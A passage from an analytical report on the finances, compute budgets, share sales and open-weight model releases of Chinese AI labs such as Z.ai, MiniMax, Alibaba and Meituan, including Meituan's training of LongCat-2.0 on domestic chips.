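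Z.ai's total may well be too low. It covers only fees to outside suppliers, not equipment that Z.ai owned. It is also hard to reconcile with the brokerage's figure of 1.15 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, which is about $160 million at the 7.2 yuan to the dollar that Denain and Wu used. That would leave only $56 million for the second half of 2024, which seems very little for a company that spent 2.2 billion yuan on R&D that year. If the true total was higher, the share that went to final runs was below 12.3%.

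### The whole bill, and what it says about the necessity claim

The totals matter more than the shares for the necessity claim. Unlike DeepSeek's $5.6 million, the totals for MiniMax and Z.ai include spending on failures. OpenAI spent about 35 times as much on R&D compute as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai. OpenAI's figure is also for an earlier period, so the gap at any one date was probably wider. A lab spending a tenth as much as OpenAI would be a real test of the claim, and both labs spent well below that.

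MiniMax is the clearer case because it rents all its research computing, so its total omits no chip purchases. Chinese subsidies may have lowered its rent, though.

Neither company is a counterexample to the claim that a lab needs *some* speculative capital, because both relied on it. MiniMax's $1.6 billion is a lot of money for a start-up with almost no revenue, but it is only about a third of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in one year. If MiniMax and Z.ai were near the frontier, the strongest claim their example allows is that a lab without a rich owner needs a modest amount of money from patient investors.

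If the dependence explanation is right, the table should show final runs taking up a larger share of a follower's budget than of a leader's. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax fits this prediction, and they note that Anthropic has accused it of training on Claude's outputs on a large scale. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

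Three labs are too few to settle the matter. MiniMax's high share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% figure is a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. The share may also reflect differences unrelated to following other labs. For instance, a lab that releases many models in a year has more final runs to count.

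The share may also fail to show how much Z.ai depended on OpenAI. Z.ai spent about $189 million on everything except final runs, and OpenAI spent $4.5 billion, so Z.ai must have run fewer experiments or much smaller ones. If Z.ai skipped most of OpenAI's dead ends and also trained much smaller models, its share could look just like OpenAI's even though it had depended on OpenAI a great deal. Checking this would require a list of the experiments each lab ran and why, which company accounts don't contain.

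### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights in mid-June 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*). About a week later, it ranked second on Code Arena's list for front-end web development, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Feng, 2026, *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*). According to Gordon's figures, a million output tokens cost $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and $50 from Fable.

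One ranking for one kind of programming is weak evidence of a model's general ability. Z.ai's own results in cybersecurity were mixed. In the first half of 2026, its model beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the CyberGym benchmark but came behind both on ExploitGym.

For very long tasks, Z.ai moved away from the group comparisons that DeepSeek used to train R1. It brought back the second network, which predicts rewards, so that the model can learn from a single attempt. Z.ai presumably thought the second network was worth the extra computing because a dozen full attempts at a long programming job are expensive.

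Z.ai spent 8.1 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) on R&D, including salaries, from the start of 2022 to June 2026. This paid for GLM-5.2 and every model before it, and is less than a quarter of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024 alone. Z.ai's listing in January raised about 4.5 billion yuan, which may have helped fund the last few months of work. The largest sums arrived in July, after GLM-5.2 was out.

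Z.ai released new models often despite a shortage of money, contrary to what the necessity claim would predict. It counts six versions in about eleven months, from GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Over that time, its score on the Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks from the firm Artificial Analysis, rose from 32 to 60.

### A company worth 1,200 times its revenue

Z.ai sold its shares at HK$116.20 each in January. On 18 June they rose 26% in a day to HK$2,094, and on 22 June the company's market value passed HK$1 trillion. The price reached its record of HK$2,980 on 26 June, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026). In mid-July the shares were still up more than 1,100% since the listing. Gordon converts HK$1 trillion to $127.6 billion and sets it against revenue of $106 million in 2025:

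$127.6 billion ÷ $106 million ≈ 1,200

At the record price of HK$2,980 a share, the ratio was even higher. The approximately 446 million shares Z.ai had at the end of June were worth about $169 billion at that price, or about 1,600 times its 2025 revenue.

These ratios overstate how expensive the shares were relative to the business, because revenue was growing very fast. Doubling the revenue for the first half of 2026 gives about $284 million a year, which lowers the ratio at a valuation of HK$1 trillion to about 450. In September Z.ai forecast that its annual recurring revenue, a projection from current subscriptions, would reach $3 billion by the end of the year. Even with that revenue, the ratio would have been over 40.

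Li (2026), in *Z.ai's HK$1tn rally tests China AI boom*, asked whether investors were pricing in a real shift in technology or were overexcited about a stock with a thin float, meaning that few of its shares were available to trade. With a thin float, a few eager buyers can set a price that nobody would pay for the whole company, which may explain part of the peak. But in July investors paid HK$1,588 a share for new stock, which valued Z.ai at about $94 billion, so the company did raise money at a high price. Days later it said that it was putting the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities, ahead of quick profits (Jiang, *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI*, 2026), which makes this an especially clear case of speculative capital.

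### The new cash

The two companies raised money seven times between January and September 2026. The listing figure for MiniMax comes from The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half*.

| 2026 | Company | What it sold | Amount raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Z.ai | Shares at HK$116.20, on listing | HK$5.0 billion ($0.6 billion) |
| 9 January | MiniMax | Shares, on listing | HK$4.8 billion ($0.6 billion) |
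| 13 July | Z.ai | Shares at HK$1,588 | HK$31.4 billion ($4.0 billion) |
| 14 July | MiniMax | Shares at HK$268 | HK$9.5 billion ($1.2 billion) |
| 16 July | MiniMax | Convertible bonds | HK$6.5 billion ($0.8 billion) |
| September | Z.ai | Shares | HK$15.7 billion ($2.0 billion) |
| September | Z.ai | Convertible bonds | 20.1 billion yuan ($3.0 billion) |

The total is about $12.3 billion. Z.ai alone raised $9.6 billion, slightly more than all Chinese AI start-ups received from private investors in 2024.

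Z.ai's share sale in July shows how a very high share price makes capital cheap. The company sold fewer than half as many shares as in January but raised six times as much. Existing owners gave up only about 4% of the company for $4 billion. At January's price, the same shares would have raised about $0.3 billion.

MiniMax had already lost much of its appeal to investors when it sold shares in July. Its shares had closed at HK$752.50 on 2 March, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026), and the July sale price was 64% lower.

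The companies' spending in the first half of 2026 gives an early hint about the acceleration claim. MiniMax more than doubled its R&D spending from a year earlier, mostly by renting more computing power for training. Z.ai raised its R&D spending by only a third, or 537 million yuan, while the cost of providing its products rose by 607 million. After it launched GLM-5 in February, demand nearly exhausted its computing capacity, and it had to pause sales of its programming subscription. Some of the new capital therefore relieved a shortage of chips for serving customers, which would not in itself make the next model arrive sooner.

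By the end of June, Z.ai had also paid 1.24 billion yuan in advance, mainly for computing services, over ten times as much as six months earlier. It planned to spend the money from September mainly on its next model and on computing infrastructure. GLM-5.3, released in August, came too soon to be much evidence of the effect of the billions from July. Z.ai made it by giving GLM-5.2 about a month of more training, without changing its size or design.

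### After the peak

Z.ai's shares lost 40% in two days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. They recovered somewhat, to HK$1,230 on 1 September, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026). By 17 September, just after the second share sale, they had fallen to HK$740. On 20 November they traded at HK$323.60, according to 每日经济新闻's *智谱港股跌超10%* (2026). That price was 89% below the record but still nearly three times the listing price, and it valued the company at about $20 billion.

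The investors who bought in July had lost about 80% of their money by then, but Z.ai kept the HK$31.4 billion. A crash in share prices makes a lab's next funding round more expensive but doesn't reduce the cash it has already raised. A lab that sold shares near the top could therefore keep spending for years, while a rival that waited might have to cut back.

The convertible bonds are less secure. A convertible bond is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares at a fixed price. Lenders presumably accepted no interest on Z.ai's bonds because they hoped to profit from a rise in the shares. The exchange price is HK$892.50, nearly three times the share price on 20 November, and at the end of that month all 20.1 billion yuan was still outstanding, according to Z.ai's monthly filing to the stock exchange, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026). Unless the shares recover before the bonds fall due in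 2027, Z.ai will have to repay or refinance more than six times what it spent on R&D in 2025. If it spends the money on computing, it will need other funds to cover the debt.

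## Alibaba's Qwen and the pace of open releases

Z.ai and MiniMax needed investors from the start, but Alibaba could pay for its Qwen models from the profits of its online shops. Qwen is therefore a test of whether a company's own earnings can replace speculative capital. Those earnings covered all of Alibaba's spending until early 2025. Its spending then outgrew the cash its businesses brought in, and in August 2026 it sold HK$80 billion of new shares.

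Most Qwen models have open weights, like the other Chinese labs' models. Companies short of money or chips have good reasons to give their models away, and some of the benefits reduce how much money a lab needs.

### Alibaba's spending

Alibaba's financial year ends in March. In the table, free cash flow is the cash from its operations minus its spending on equipment and buildings. When the figure is negative, the company is drawing on savings or outside money.

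| Billion yuan | Cash from operations | Free cash flow | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to March 2024 | 182.6 | 156.2 | 26 |
| Year to March 2025 | 163.5 | 73.9 | 90 |
| Year to March 2026 | 76.2 | −46.6 | 123 |
| April to September 2026 | 39 | −79.1 | 118.2 |

In 2025, Alibaba reported the cash flows for the first two years. Each figure without a decimal is calculated from the other two in its row. This method is fairly accurate. For the quarter to June 2026, it gives capital spending of 67.6 billion yuan, and Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) gives 67.7 billion.

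These figures cover the whole group, but AI and cloud computing probably account for nearly all of the recent capital spending. Alibaba's finance chief, Toby Xu, said in November 2025 that the group had spent about 120 billion yuan on them over the previous four quarters. The group spent almost as much in the six months to September 2026. 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) attributes some of the increase to higher prices for chip components, so computing capacity probably grew more slowly than spending.

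Alibaba's free cash flow turned negative mainly because of weaker operations, not spending on AI infrastructure. It fell by 120 billion yuan between the years to March 2025 and March 2026, with 87 billion of that coming from weaker operations and 33 billion from higher capital spending. Alibaba attributes the operating decline mainly to its push into fast delivery of food and groceries, though the cost of winning users for the Qwen app also contributed.

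Alibaba covered most of the shortfall from its savings. It still had 520.8 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments in March 2026, before subtracting debt. It had also borrowed $3.2 billion through convertible notes in September 2025 and had used all but $518 million of that by March, so it had received some money from investors before the share sale. The amount was small compared with a year's capital spending of about $18 billion.

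Qwen itself costs much less than these totals. Many of the servers are used by Alibaba's cloud customers, who paid 17.9 billion yuan for AI products in the September quarter (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). The closest thing to a budget for Qwen is the loss of the division that contains the model labs and the Qwen apps, which was 13.9 billion yuan in the June quarter and 10.5 billion in the September quarter, or about $3.6 billion in total. That is twelve times Z.ai's adjusted loss for the first half of 2026, but it includes the cost of running a free consumer app. Alibaba's e-commerce division earned 39.7 billion yuan in the June quarter alone, so the group could absorb the loss.

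Final training runs are a small part of total costs. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, puts the training compute for Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's largest model of 2025, at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With the chip prices and speeds that Denain and Wu assumed for other Chinese labs, a run of that size would cost about $18 million to $84 million.

### The share sale

On 23 August 2026 Alibaba arranged to sell 710 million new shares at HK$112.70 each and said that all the proceeds would go into AI. It was the company's first sale of new shares since it listed in Hong Kong in 2019, and orders exceeded the offering within an hour, according to The Star's *Alibaba's share sale signals massive AI push* (2026). Maples Group, a law firm that advised on the sale, confirmed that it raised the full HK$80 billion (about $10.2 billion), roughly what Alibaba had spent on equipment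 and buildings in the June quarter.

Whether this was speculative capital depends on the price. At HK$112.70 a share, Alibaba was worth about $276 billion, which is 18 times its net profit for the year to March 2026, or 31 times its adjusted profit, which excludes gains on investments. Z.ai, by contrast, had no profits when investors valued it at 1,200 times its revenue. Alibaba's new shareholders were betting on AI, but they were also buying part of a business that already made substantial profits.

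The company could also have delayed the sale, since it had 474.5 billion yuan in liquid assets at the end of June, enough to cover ten more quarters with the same cash outflow. The sale is therefore better evidence that managers expected heavy spending to continue and wanted to keep a reserve than that earnings and savings had run out.

By November, access to chips looked like a bigger constraint than money. In May, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had said that investment in AI infrastructure over the next five years would far exceed the 380 billion yuan in the original three-year plan, according to Yicai Global (2026). In November, days after the US tightened its rules on overseas data centres, Wu said that Alibaba might lower its long-term targets for computing capacity and investment. 饶 reports that Wu still expected spending to be heaviest in 2027 and early 2028, and free cash flow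 to turn positive in the second half of 2028.

The years before 2026 matter most for testing whether frontier competition needs abundant speculative capital. Alibaba's free cash flow was comfortably positive while it developed Qwen3, released in April 2025. The money came from shoppers and merchants and didn't depend on investors' hopes for AI. If Qwen was near the frontier, then companies like Alibaba don't need abundant speculative capital to compete there.

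### Tencent, ByteDance and the American cloud companies

Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, is following a similar path with its Hy models. 李 (2026) reports in *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？* that Tencent's capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 was almost three times that of a year earlier. In the third quarter, it had negative free cash flow of 69.1 billion yuan despite a net profit of 63.6 billion. Advance payments for computing had reduced its cash from operations to 2.6 billion. Tencent expects cash spending to stay near its peak through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026).

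ByteDance is a private company and publishes no comparable accounts, so the table uses Zhao's estimate for 2025.

| Company | Period | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | January to September 2026 | 145 billion yuan ($21 billion) |
| Tencent | January to September 2026 | 166 billion yuan ($24 billion) |
| ByteDance (AI infrastructure only) | 2025 | $21 billion |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta | 2026, expected | $725 billion |

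The Alibaba figure is the sum of three quarters, the earliest from Alibaba's results for March. The American figure comes from an August report in The Standard.

At that rate, Alibaba and Tencent would together spend about $61 billion in a full year. The four American companies would outspend them twelve to one, or about nine to one if ByteDance is included and spends as much as it did in 2025. That is close to the 2025 ratio. Luong cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers that year, but a Bank of America forecast put China's total at up to $98 billion, so the ratio depends heavily on whose estimate is used and what spending it covers.

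Bloomberg Intelligence had expected Chinese spending to stay flat in 2026, but Alibaba and Tencent alone passed its figure for 2025 within nine months. The new spending came from companies with large profits, and new shares funded only part of it, so a fall in AI share prices would threaten it less than it would threaten Z.ai's spending.

### Lin Junyang on the compute gap

In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead of the Qwen team, told a conference at Tsinghua University that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones. According to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), Lin said that OpenAI and others were putting huge resources into the next generation of research, while Chinese labs were "stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand", which took the vast majority of their compute.

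A technical lead has an interest in asking for more chips, and Lin gave no figures for Qwen. But Luong's figures for training runs fit the claim. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, 33 times as much as Qwen3-Max.

The low end of Lin's range is close to the gap in capital spending. If American companies spend about nine times as much but have up to a hundred times the compute, money can't explain the whole difference. Chinese companies also face export controls and have had fewer years to build up a stock of chips. Alibaba's profits could make up for a lack of investors' money much more easily than for a lack of chips.

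The share of chips that goes to customers matters for the acceleration claim because research gets what is left over. If serving customers takes 80 of a company's 100 chips, adding 25 chips for research would increase the research team's supply from 20 to 45 and let it run more than twice as many experiments. But if customer demand also grows by 25 chips, the team gets nothing. New money could therefore speed up research a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how fast use of the models grows. At Alibaba, use was growing very fast. By September 2026, its revenue from AI products had more than doubled year on year for 13 quarters in a row.

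Speakers at the same event put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20%. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful and thought the leading company by then could be Chinese. Yao said Chinese researchers were already expert at getting the most out of few chips but were unwilling to take risks on a new approach. If Yao is right, this is a problem of research culture, and money might help only indirectly, by making failures easier to afford.

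### Open releases since January 2025

Despite the shortage of compute, Chinese labs have released models quickly. The table lists their main open-weight language models from January 2025 to August 2026. It groups releases of the same size, and a dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Lab | Models and launch dates | Total parameters (active) | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1, January 2025; V3-0324, March; R1-0528, May; V3.1, August; V3.2, December | 671 billion (37 billion) | MIT |
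| DeepSeek | V4-Pro, April 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | MIT |
| Qwen | QwQ-32B, March 2025 | 32 billion (all) | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen | Qwen3, April 2025 | 235 billion (22 billion) | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen | Qwen3-Coder, July 2025 | 480 billion (35 billion) | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5, February 2026 | 397 billion (17 billion) | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen | Qwen3.8-Max, August 2026 | 2.4 trillion (–) | – |
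| Moonshot | Kimi K2, July 2025; K2 Thinking, November; K2.5, January 2026 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | Modified MIT |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2.8 trillion (–) | Kimi K3 License |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5, July 2025; GLM-4.6, September | 355 billion (32 billion) | MIT |
| Z.ai | GLM-5, February 2026 | 744 billion (40 billion) | MIT |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | – | – |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-01, January 2025 | 456 billion (46 billion) | Company's own |
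| MiniMax | M1, June 2025 | 456 billion (46 billion) | Apache 2.0 |
| MiniMax | M2, October 2025 | 230 billion (10 billion) | MIT |
| MiniMax | M2.5, February 2026 | 230 billion (10 billion) | Modified MIT |
| MiniMax | M3, by July 2026 | – | – |
| Meituan | LongCat-Flash, September 2025 | 560 billion (27 billion) | MIT |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard software licences that let anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice with it. Moonshot's modified MIT licence for Kimi K2 also requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name.

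The average interval between releases is the time from the first to the last, divided by the number of gaps between them.

| Lab | Releases counted | Time covered | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 6, GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.3 (its own count) | 11 months | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek | 6, R1 to V4-Pro | 15 months | 3.0 months |
| Moonshot | 4, K2 to K3 | 12 months | 4.0 months |
| Qwen | 5, QwQ-32B to Qwen3.8-Max | 17 months | 4.3 months |
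| MiniMax | 4, MiniMax-01 to M2.5 | 13 months | 4.3 months |

Except for Z.ai's, these intervals are upper limits, because the list omits small models and minor updates. This matters most for Qwen, which publishes models in many sizes. Alibaba says Qwen3.8-Max came out within three months of the previous version.

Poorly funded labs did not slow their releases of frontier models in 2025, as they should have if the necessity claim were right. But frequent releases take less compute than they appear to. All five of DeepSeek's 2025 releases had the design and size of V3, and DeepSeek improved them mainly with further training. It did not release a much larger model until April 2026, 16 months after V3. Moonshot took a year to go from K2 to K3. Labs with little compute can update a model every few months but start a much bigger one far less often, which fits the acceleration claim fairly well.

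The releases come in bunches, as the dependence explanation predicts. Kimi K2, Qwen3-Coder and GLM-4.5 came out within three weeks of each other in July 2025, and GLM-5, M2.5 and Qwen3.5 within a week in February 2026. The February bunch is more simply explained by the labs' hurry to publish before the Lunar New Year holiday. The labs also compete with each other for attention, so bunching is poor evidence that they were all waiting for an American breakthrough.

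### Why labs give their models away

A lab that publishes its weights doesn't have to serve every user itself. Taboga notes that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after launching Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its capacity. Once the weights are public, other companies can buy the chips and run the model. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) describes how CoreWeave and other Nvidia-backed cloud companies compete to offer new Chinese models on release. These companies can buy chips that export controls keep from the labs, but a permissive licence also lets them run the models without paying the labs.

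Outside developers also improve the models by adapting them to particular languages or jobs, fixing bugs and writing software that runs them faster. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, built on one of Moonshot's models, and the legal AI company Harvey is building on K3. The labs use each other's work too. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's answers and released the results, which gave it a range of cheap reasoning models without paying to pre-train them. This sharing probably lowers what each lab has to spend, though the labs as a group still have to pay for the original research.

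Open weights lower prices, which hurts rivals that depend on high ones. If one host charges much more than the cost of running the chips, another can offer the same model for less. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens at its release, and OpenAI's o1-preview cost $60. A year later, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Luong gives their average prices as $1.20 and $4.81 per million tokens, respectively.

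Cheap models suit Alibaba well because it sells the cloud computing used to run them. Taboga argues that open weights shift profits towards companies with other assets, such as data centres and existing customers. Share prices after the launch of K3 fit this argument. From 15 to 17 July 2026, Alibaba's shares fell 0.7% and Tencent's 1.3%, while MiniMax's fell 17.1% and Z.ai's 35.1%. Other news was also moving markets that week, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Even so, Z.ai and MiniMax take a greater risk than Alibaba by helping to make models cheap.

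Open release also helps with recruitment. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in the July 2024 interview that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work, and that this attracts them to a company. A lab that can't match American salaries can use a public reputation to recruit engineers at fairly low cost.

Open releases also let labs reach foreign companies that won't send data to a Chinese server, since those companies can run the models on their own machines. Luong says Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software, so a lab gives up less revenue by making its models free. The Chinese government also promotes open AI. Luong doesn't settle whether the labs actually prefer openness or are responding to their constraints.

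### How widely people use them

By March 2026 developers had published over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Luong calls Qwen the largest model family on the site. Alibaba had claimed more than 180,000 derivatives in its results for September 2025, according to ShareCompare's *Alibaba posts stronger revenue amid AI quick delivery push*. Either number shows that Qwen is popular with developers, but many derivatives are compressed copies or small experiments, so the count is a poor measure of how much research Alibaba gets back.

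Figures for actual use come mostly from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between hundreds of models. The four largest American labs' share of its traffic reportedly fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. The ranking that July is better documented. Chinese open-weight models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places by weekly tokens, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*.

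The American labs' share of OpenRouter traffic fell to 23% over those 18 months, but they still handled more tokens at the end than at the start if total traffic grew more than 2.8-fold. Taboga finds that use of closed models kept growing after R1.

OpenRouter also attracts an unusual group of customers. Developers go there to compare models and prices, while many large companies buy directly from a lab or through their usual cloud provider. The figures exclude ChatGPT's users. They also exclude companies that run open models on their own machines, so they leave out some use of Chinese models.

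Token share is also a poor measure of spending. If American models had 23% of the tokens and cost ten times as much per token as the rest, they would take about 75% of the spending. Some price gaps are that large. Claude Fable 5, for example, costs over 11 times as much per output token as GLM-5.2. Some models also use far more tokens than others for the same job. Kimi K3 used about 130 million output tokens to complete Artificial Analysis' tests, while the median model used 63 million.

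Comparing the labs by revenue gives a very different result from OpenRouter's ranking. In August 2026, 虎嗅网 put the combined annualised revenue of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot at slightly over $2 billion, and that of OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $100 billion. The Chinese estimate rests partly on market rumours, but even if it is off by a factor of two or three, popularity among developers had not yet produced nearly enough revenue to pay for a frontier lab.

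### Moves back towards closed models

The labs have begun trying to earn more from their best models. Moonshot wrote its own licence for K3, which 虎嗅网 interprets as an attempt to get paid for use that earlier licences had allowed for free. It also charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, far more than DeepSeek had charged for R1 but half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol.

In 2025, Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max and offered the model only as a paid service, while it continued to publish the weights of smaller models. In August 2026, it released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which is more than twice as large as Qwen3-Max. A company that sells cloud computing can gain from a popular open model even if others also run it, though it loses some sales to them.

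Some American companies are moving in the opposite direction, toward open models. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, debuted with an open-weight model in the same week as K3, and Nvidia is expanding its open models to sell more chips.

More money could give the Chinese start-ups less reason to release their models openly. A lab with enough chips to serve its own customers loses more sales when other companies host its models, and investors who paid a high price for its shares will want those sales. If the large sums of 2026 make labs more secretive, each will have to fund more of its own research, and some of the new money will go to work that the labs used to get from each other for free.

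## Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and the shortage of chips

US rules restrict what Chinese labs can get from Nvidia, so the value of the billions they raised in 2026 depends partly on how good Chinese chips are and how many of them Chinese factories can make.

The most ambitious test so far comes from Meituan, the food-delivery company. On 30 June 2026 it announced LongCat-2.0, a language model with 1.6 trillion parameters that it said was trained entirely on Chinese processors. Meituan paid for its AI work out of its own business, much as Alibaba did for Qwen, so the case adds little evidence about whether labs need investors' money, but more about chips.

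### What Meituan reported

LongCat-2.0 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 48 billion parameters per token. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the model's Hugging Face page, reports pre-training on more than 35 trillion tokens. Nugraha (2026), in *LongCat 2.0*, quotes the company's launch post, which describes the hardware as "over 50K AI ASICs", or chips designed for one kind of work. Once running steadily, the cluster processed more than 1 trillion tokens a day, according to 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*.

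These figures are consistent. At a trillion tokens a day, 35 trillion tokens take 35 days, and Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's account, gives the training time as over a month. That makes about 1.75 million chip-days, or 42 million chip-hours. The usual formula for training compute (6 × active parameters × tokens) can then be used to estimate how much work each chip did.

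| Pre-training run | Chips | Total FLOP | FLOP per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| LongCat-2.0 | over 50,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 × 10¹⁴ |

Each of Meituan's chips did about a fifth as much work as one of DeepSeek's H800s. At DeepSeek's rate, about 10,000 H800s could have done the whole run in the same 35 days. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic made its training faster, and because the formula leaves out the extra work of attention over very long passages, which Meituan trained on heavily.

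Slow chips can provide compute as cheaply as fast ones if they rent for proportionately less. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for an H800, Meituan's run would cost $84 million. At 40 cents an hour, it would cost about $17 million, roughly what it would cost on H800s. But a lab needs five times as many of the slower chips, along with the space, power and connections for them.

The run was also fairly small by American standards. It used about two-thirds of the compute that Luong estimates for Qwen3-Max and a fiftieth of the estimate for xAI's Grok 4.

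### What outsiders can check

| Meituan's claim | Evidence available to outsiders |
|---|---|
| Size and design of the model | Anyone can inspect the published weights |
| Test scores | Anyone with enough chips can repeat the public tests |
| The model runs on Chinese chips | Three Chinese chip companies say that theirs support it |
| Meituan trained it only on Chinese chips | Indirect evidence that Huawei's chips were involved |
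| Number of chips, tokens and failures | Only Meituan's figures, which agree fairly well with each other |

Meituan released the weights on 6 July under an MIT licence, and Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX quickly confirmed that their chips could run the model, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026). Nugraha found that the published files limit the model to about 262,000 tokens at a time, although Meituan advertises a million. Meituan had published no full technical report.

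Meituan has not named its chip supplier. Nugraha notes that the launch post refers to "alternative hardware platforms" and never uses the words "Chinese" or "domestic", but 杨 reports that the Chinese announcement said the chips were domestic. The best clue is a WeChat post in which Meituan said it had used Huawei's software for communication between chips (Shen, 2026, *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*). That software is for Huawei's Ascend chips, so Huawei very probably supplied at least a large part of the cluster.

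Many outsiders have concluded from this that the chips were Ascend 910Cs, but Tabbit points out that there is no official confirmation. Meituan says its chips have much less memory than the H800's 80 GB, whereas a 910C has 128 GB, split into two halves of 64 GB. Either Meituan counted each half as a chip and had about 25,000 complete 910Cs, or it used something older.

Meituan's claim to be first also needs qualifying. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes another Chinese model family that had reached a trillion parameters on Ascend chips by December 2025, though Meituan may well be the first to do so with 50,000 chips.

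A larger gap in the evidence is that Meituan's claim covers the training run and deployment of the finished model, but not the experiments. Labs spend most of their compute on experiments, so a company could train its released model on Chinese chips and still depend on Nvidia for much of its research.

### Keeping 50,000 chips working

In a large training run, every chip has to finish its part of a step before the next step can start, so one broken chip can hold up all the others. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 50,000 would have about 27 failures a day. Meituan wrote software that detects faults, adds or removes chips while training continues, and restarts the work automatically. The company says this cut the daily failure rate by more than 70%, but it doesn't say what the rate was before.

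Chips can also produce wrong numbers without crashing. Meituan rewrote basic operations so that they give the same result, bit for bit, whenever they run on the same data. Engineers can then repeat a calculation and treat any difference as a sign of a faulty chip. The company says it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model.

Communication between machines was another problem. Tabbit says that fast connections within groups of up to 48 machines raised training speed by about 30%. Meituan puts the total gain from its engineering at over 35%, compared with a simple version of the same system. 杨 reports a 1.5-fold improvement in the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. Meituan's and 杨's figures may use different starting points.

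*LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of how the hardware shaped the model. Meituan started from a method that DeepSeek had published for long passages. The model uses a small scoring component, the indexer, to pick the 2,048 earlier tokens most relevant to the current one, and reads only those.

On Meituan's chips this worked badly, because the chosen tokens lie scattered through memory. Each core can keep about 50 memory requests of 512 bytes going at once. The stored data for one token takes up 1,152 bytes, so it needs three requests and fills only 75% of them:

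3 ÷ 50 × 75% = 4.5% of peak memory speed

To fix this, Meituan reserved part of the selection for the first few tokens and the most recent ones. The tokens in each group sit next to each other, so the chip can read them in long stretches. The indexer was also slow because it still had to score every earlier token. At a million tokens, it took 90% of the time in each attention layer. Meituan trained one layer's indexer to choose tokens for the next layer as well, which roughly halves that work.

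Zan and colleagues found that models with these changes performed about as well as models that read every token. They say the savings made it possible to train LongCat-2.0 on million-token passages "under a limited compute budget". The design changes made up for some of what the chips lacked, but they required a team with both skill and time. Meituan had been adapting its work to Chinese chips since 2023, according to 王 in *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练*.

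### How good the model is

Meituan compared LongCat-2.0 with American models on ten benchmarks, including these four.

| Benchmark | LongCat-2.0 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing software) | 59.5 | 58.6 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks by typed command) | 70.8 | 73.8 | 78.9 |
| GPQA-diamond (hard science questions) | 88.9 | 93.6 | 92.4 |
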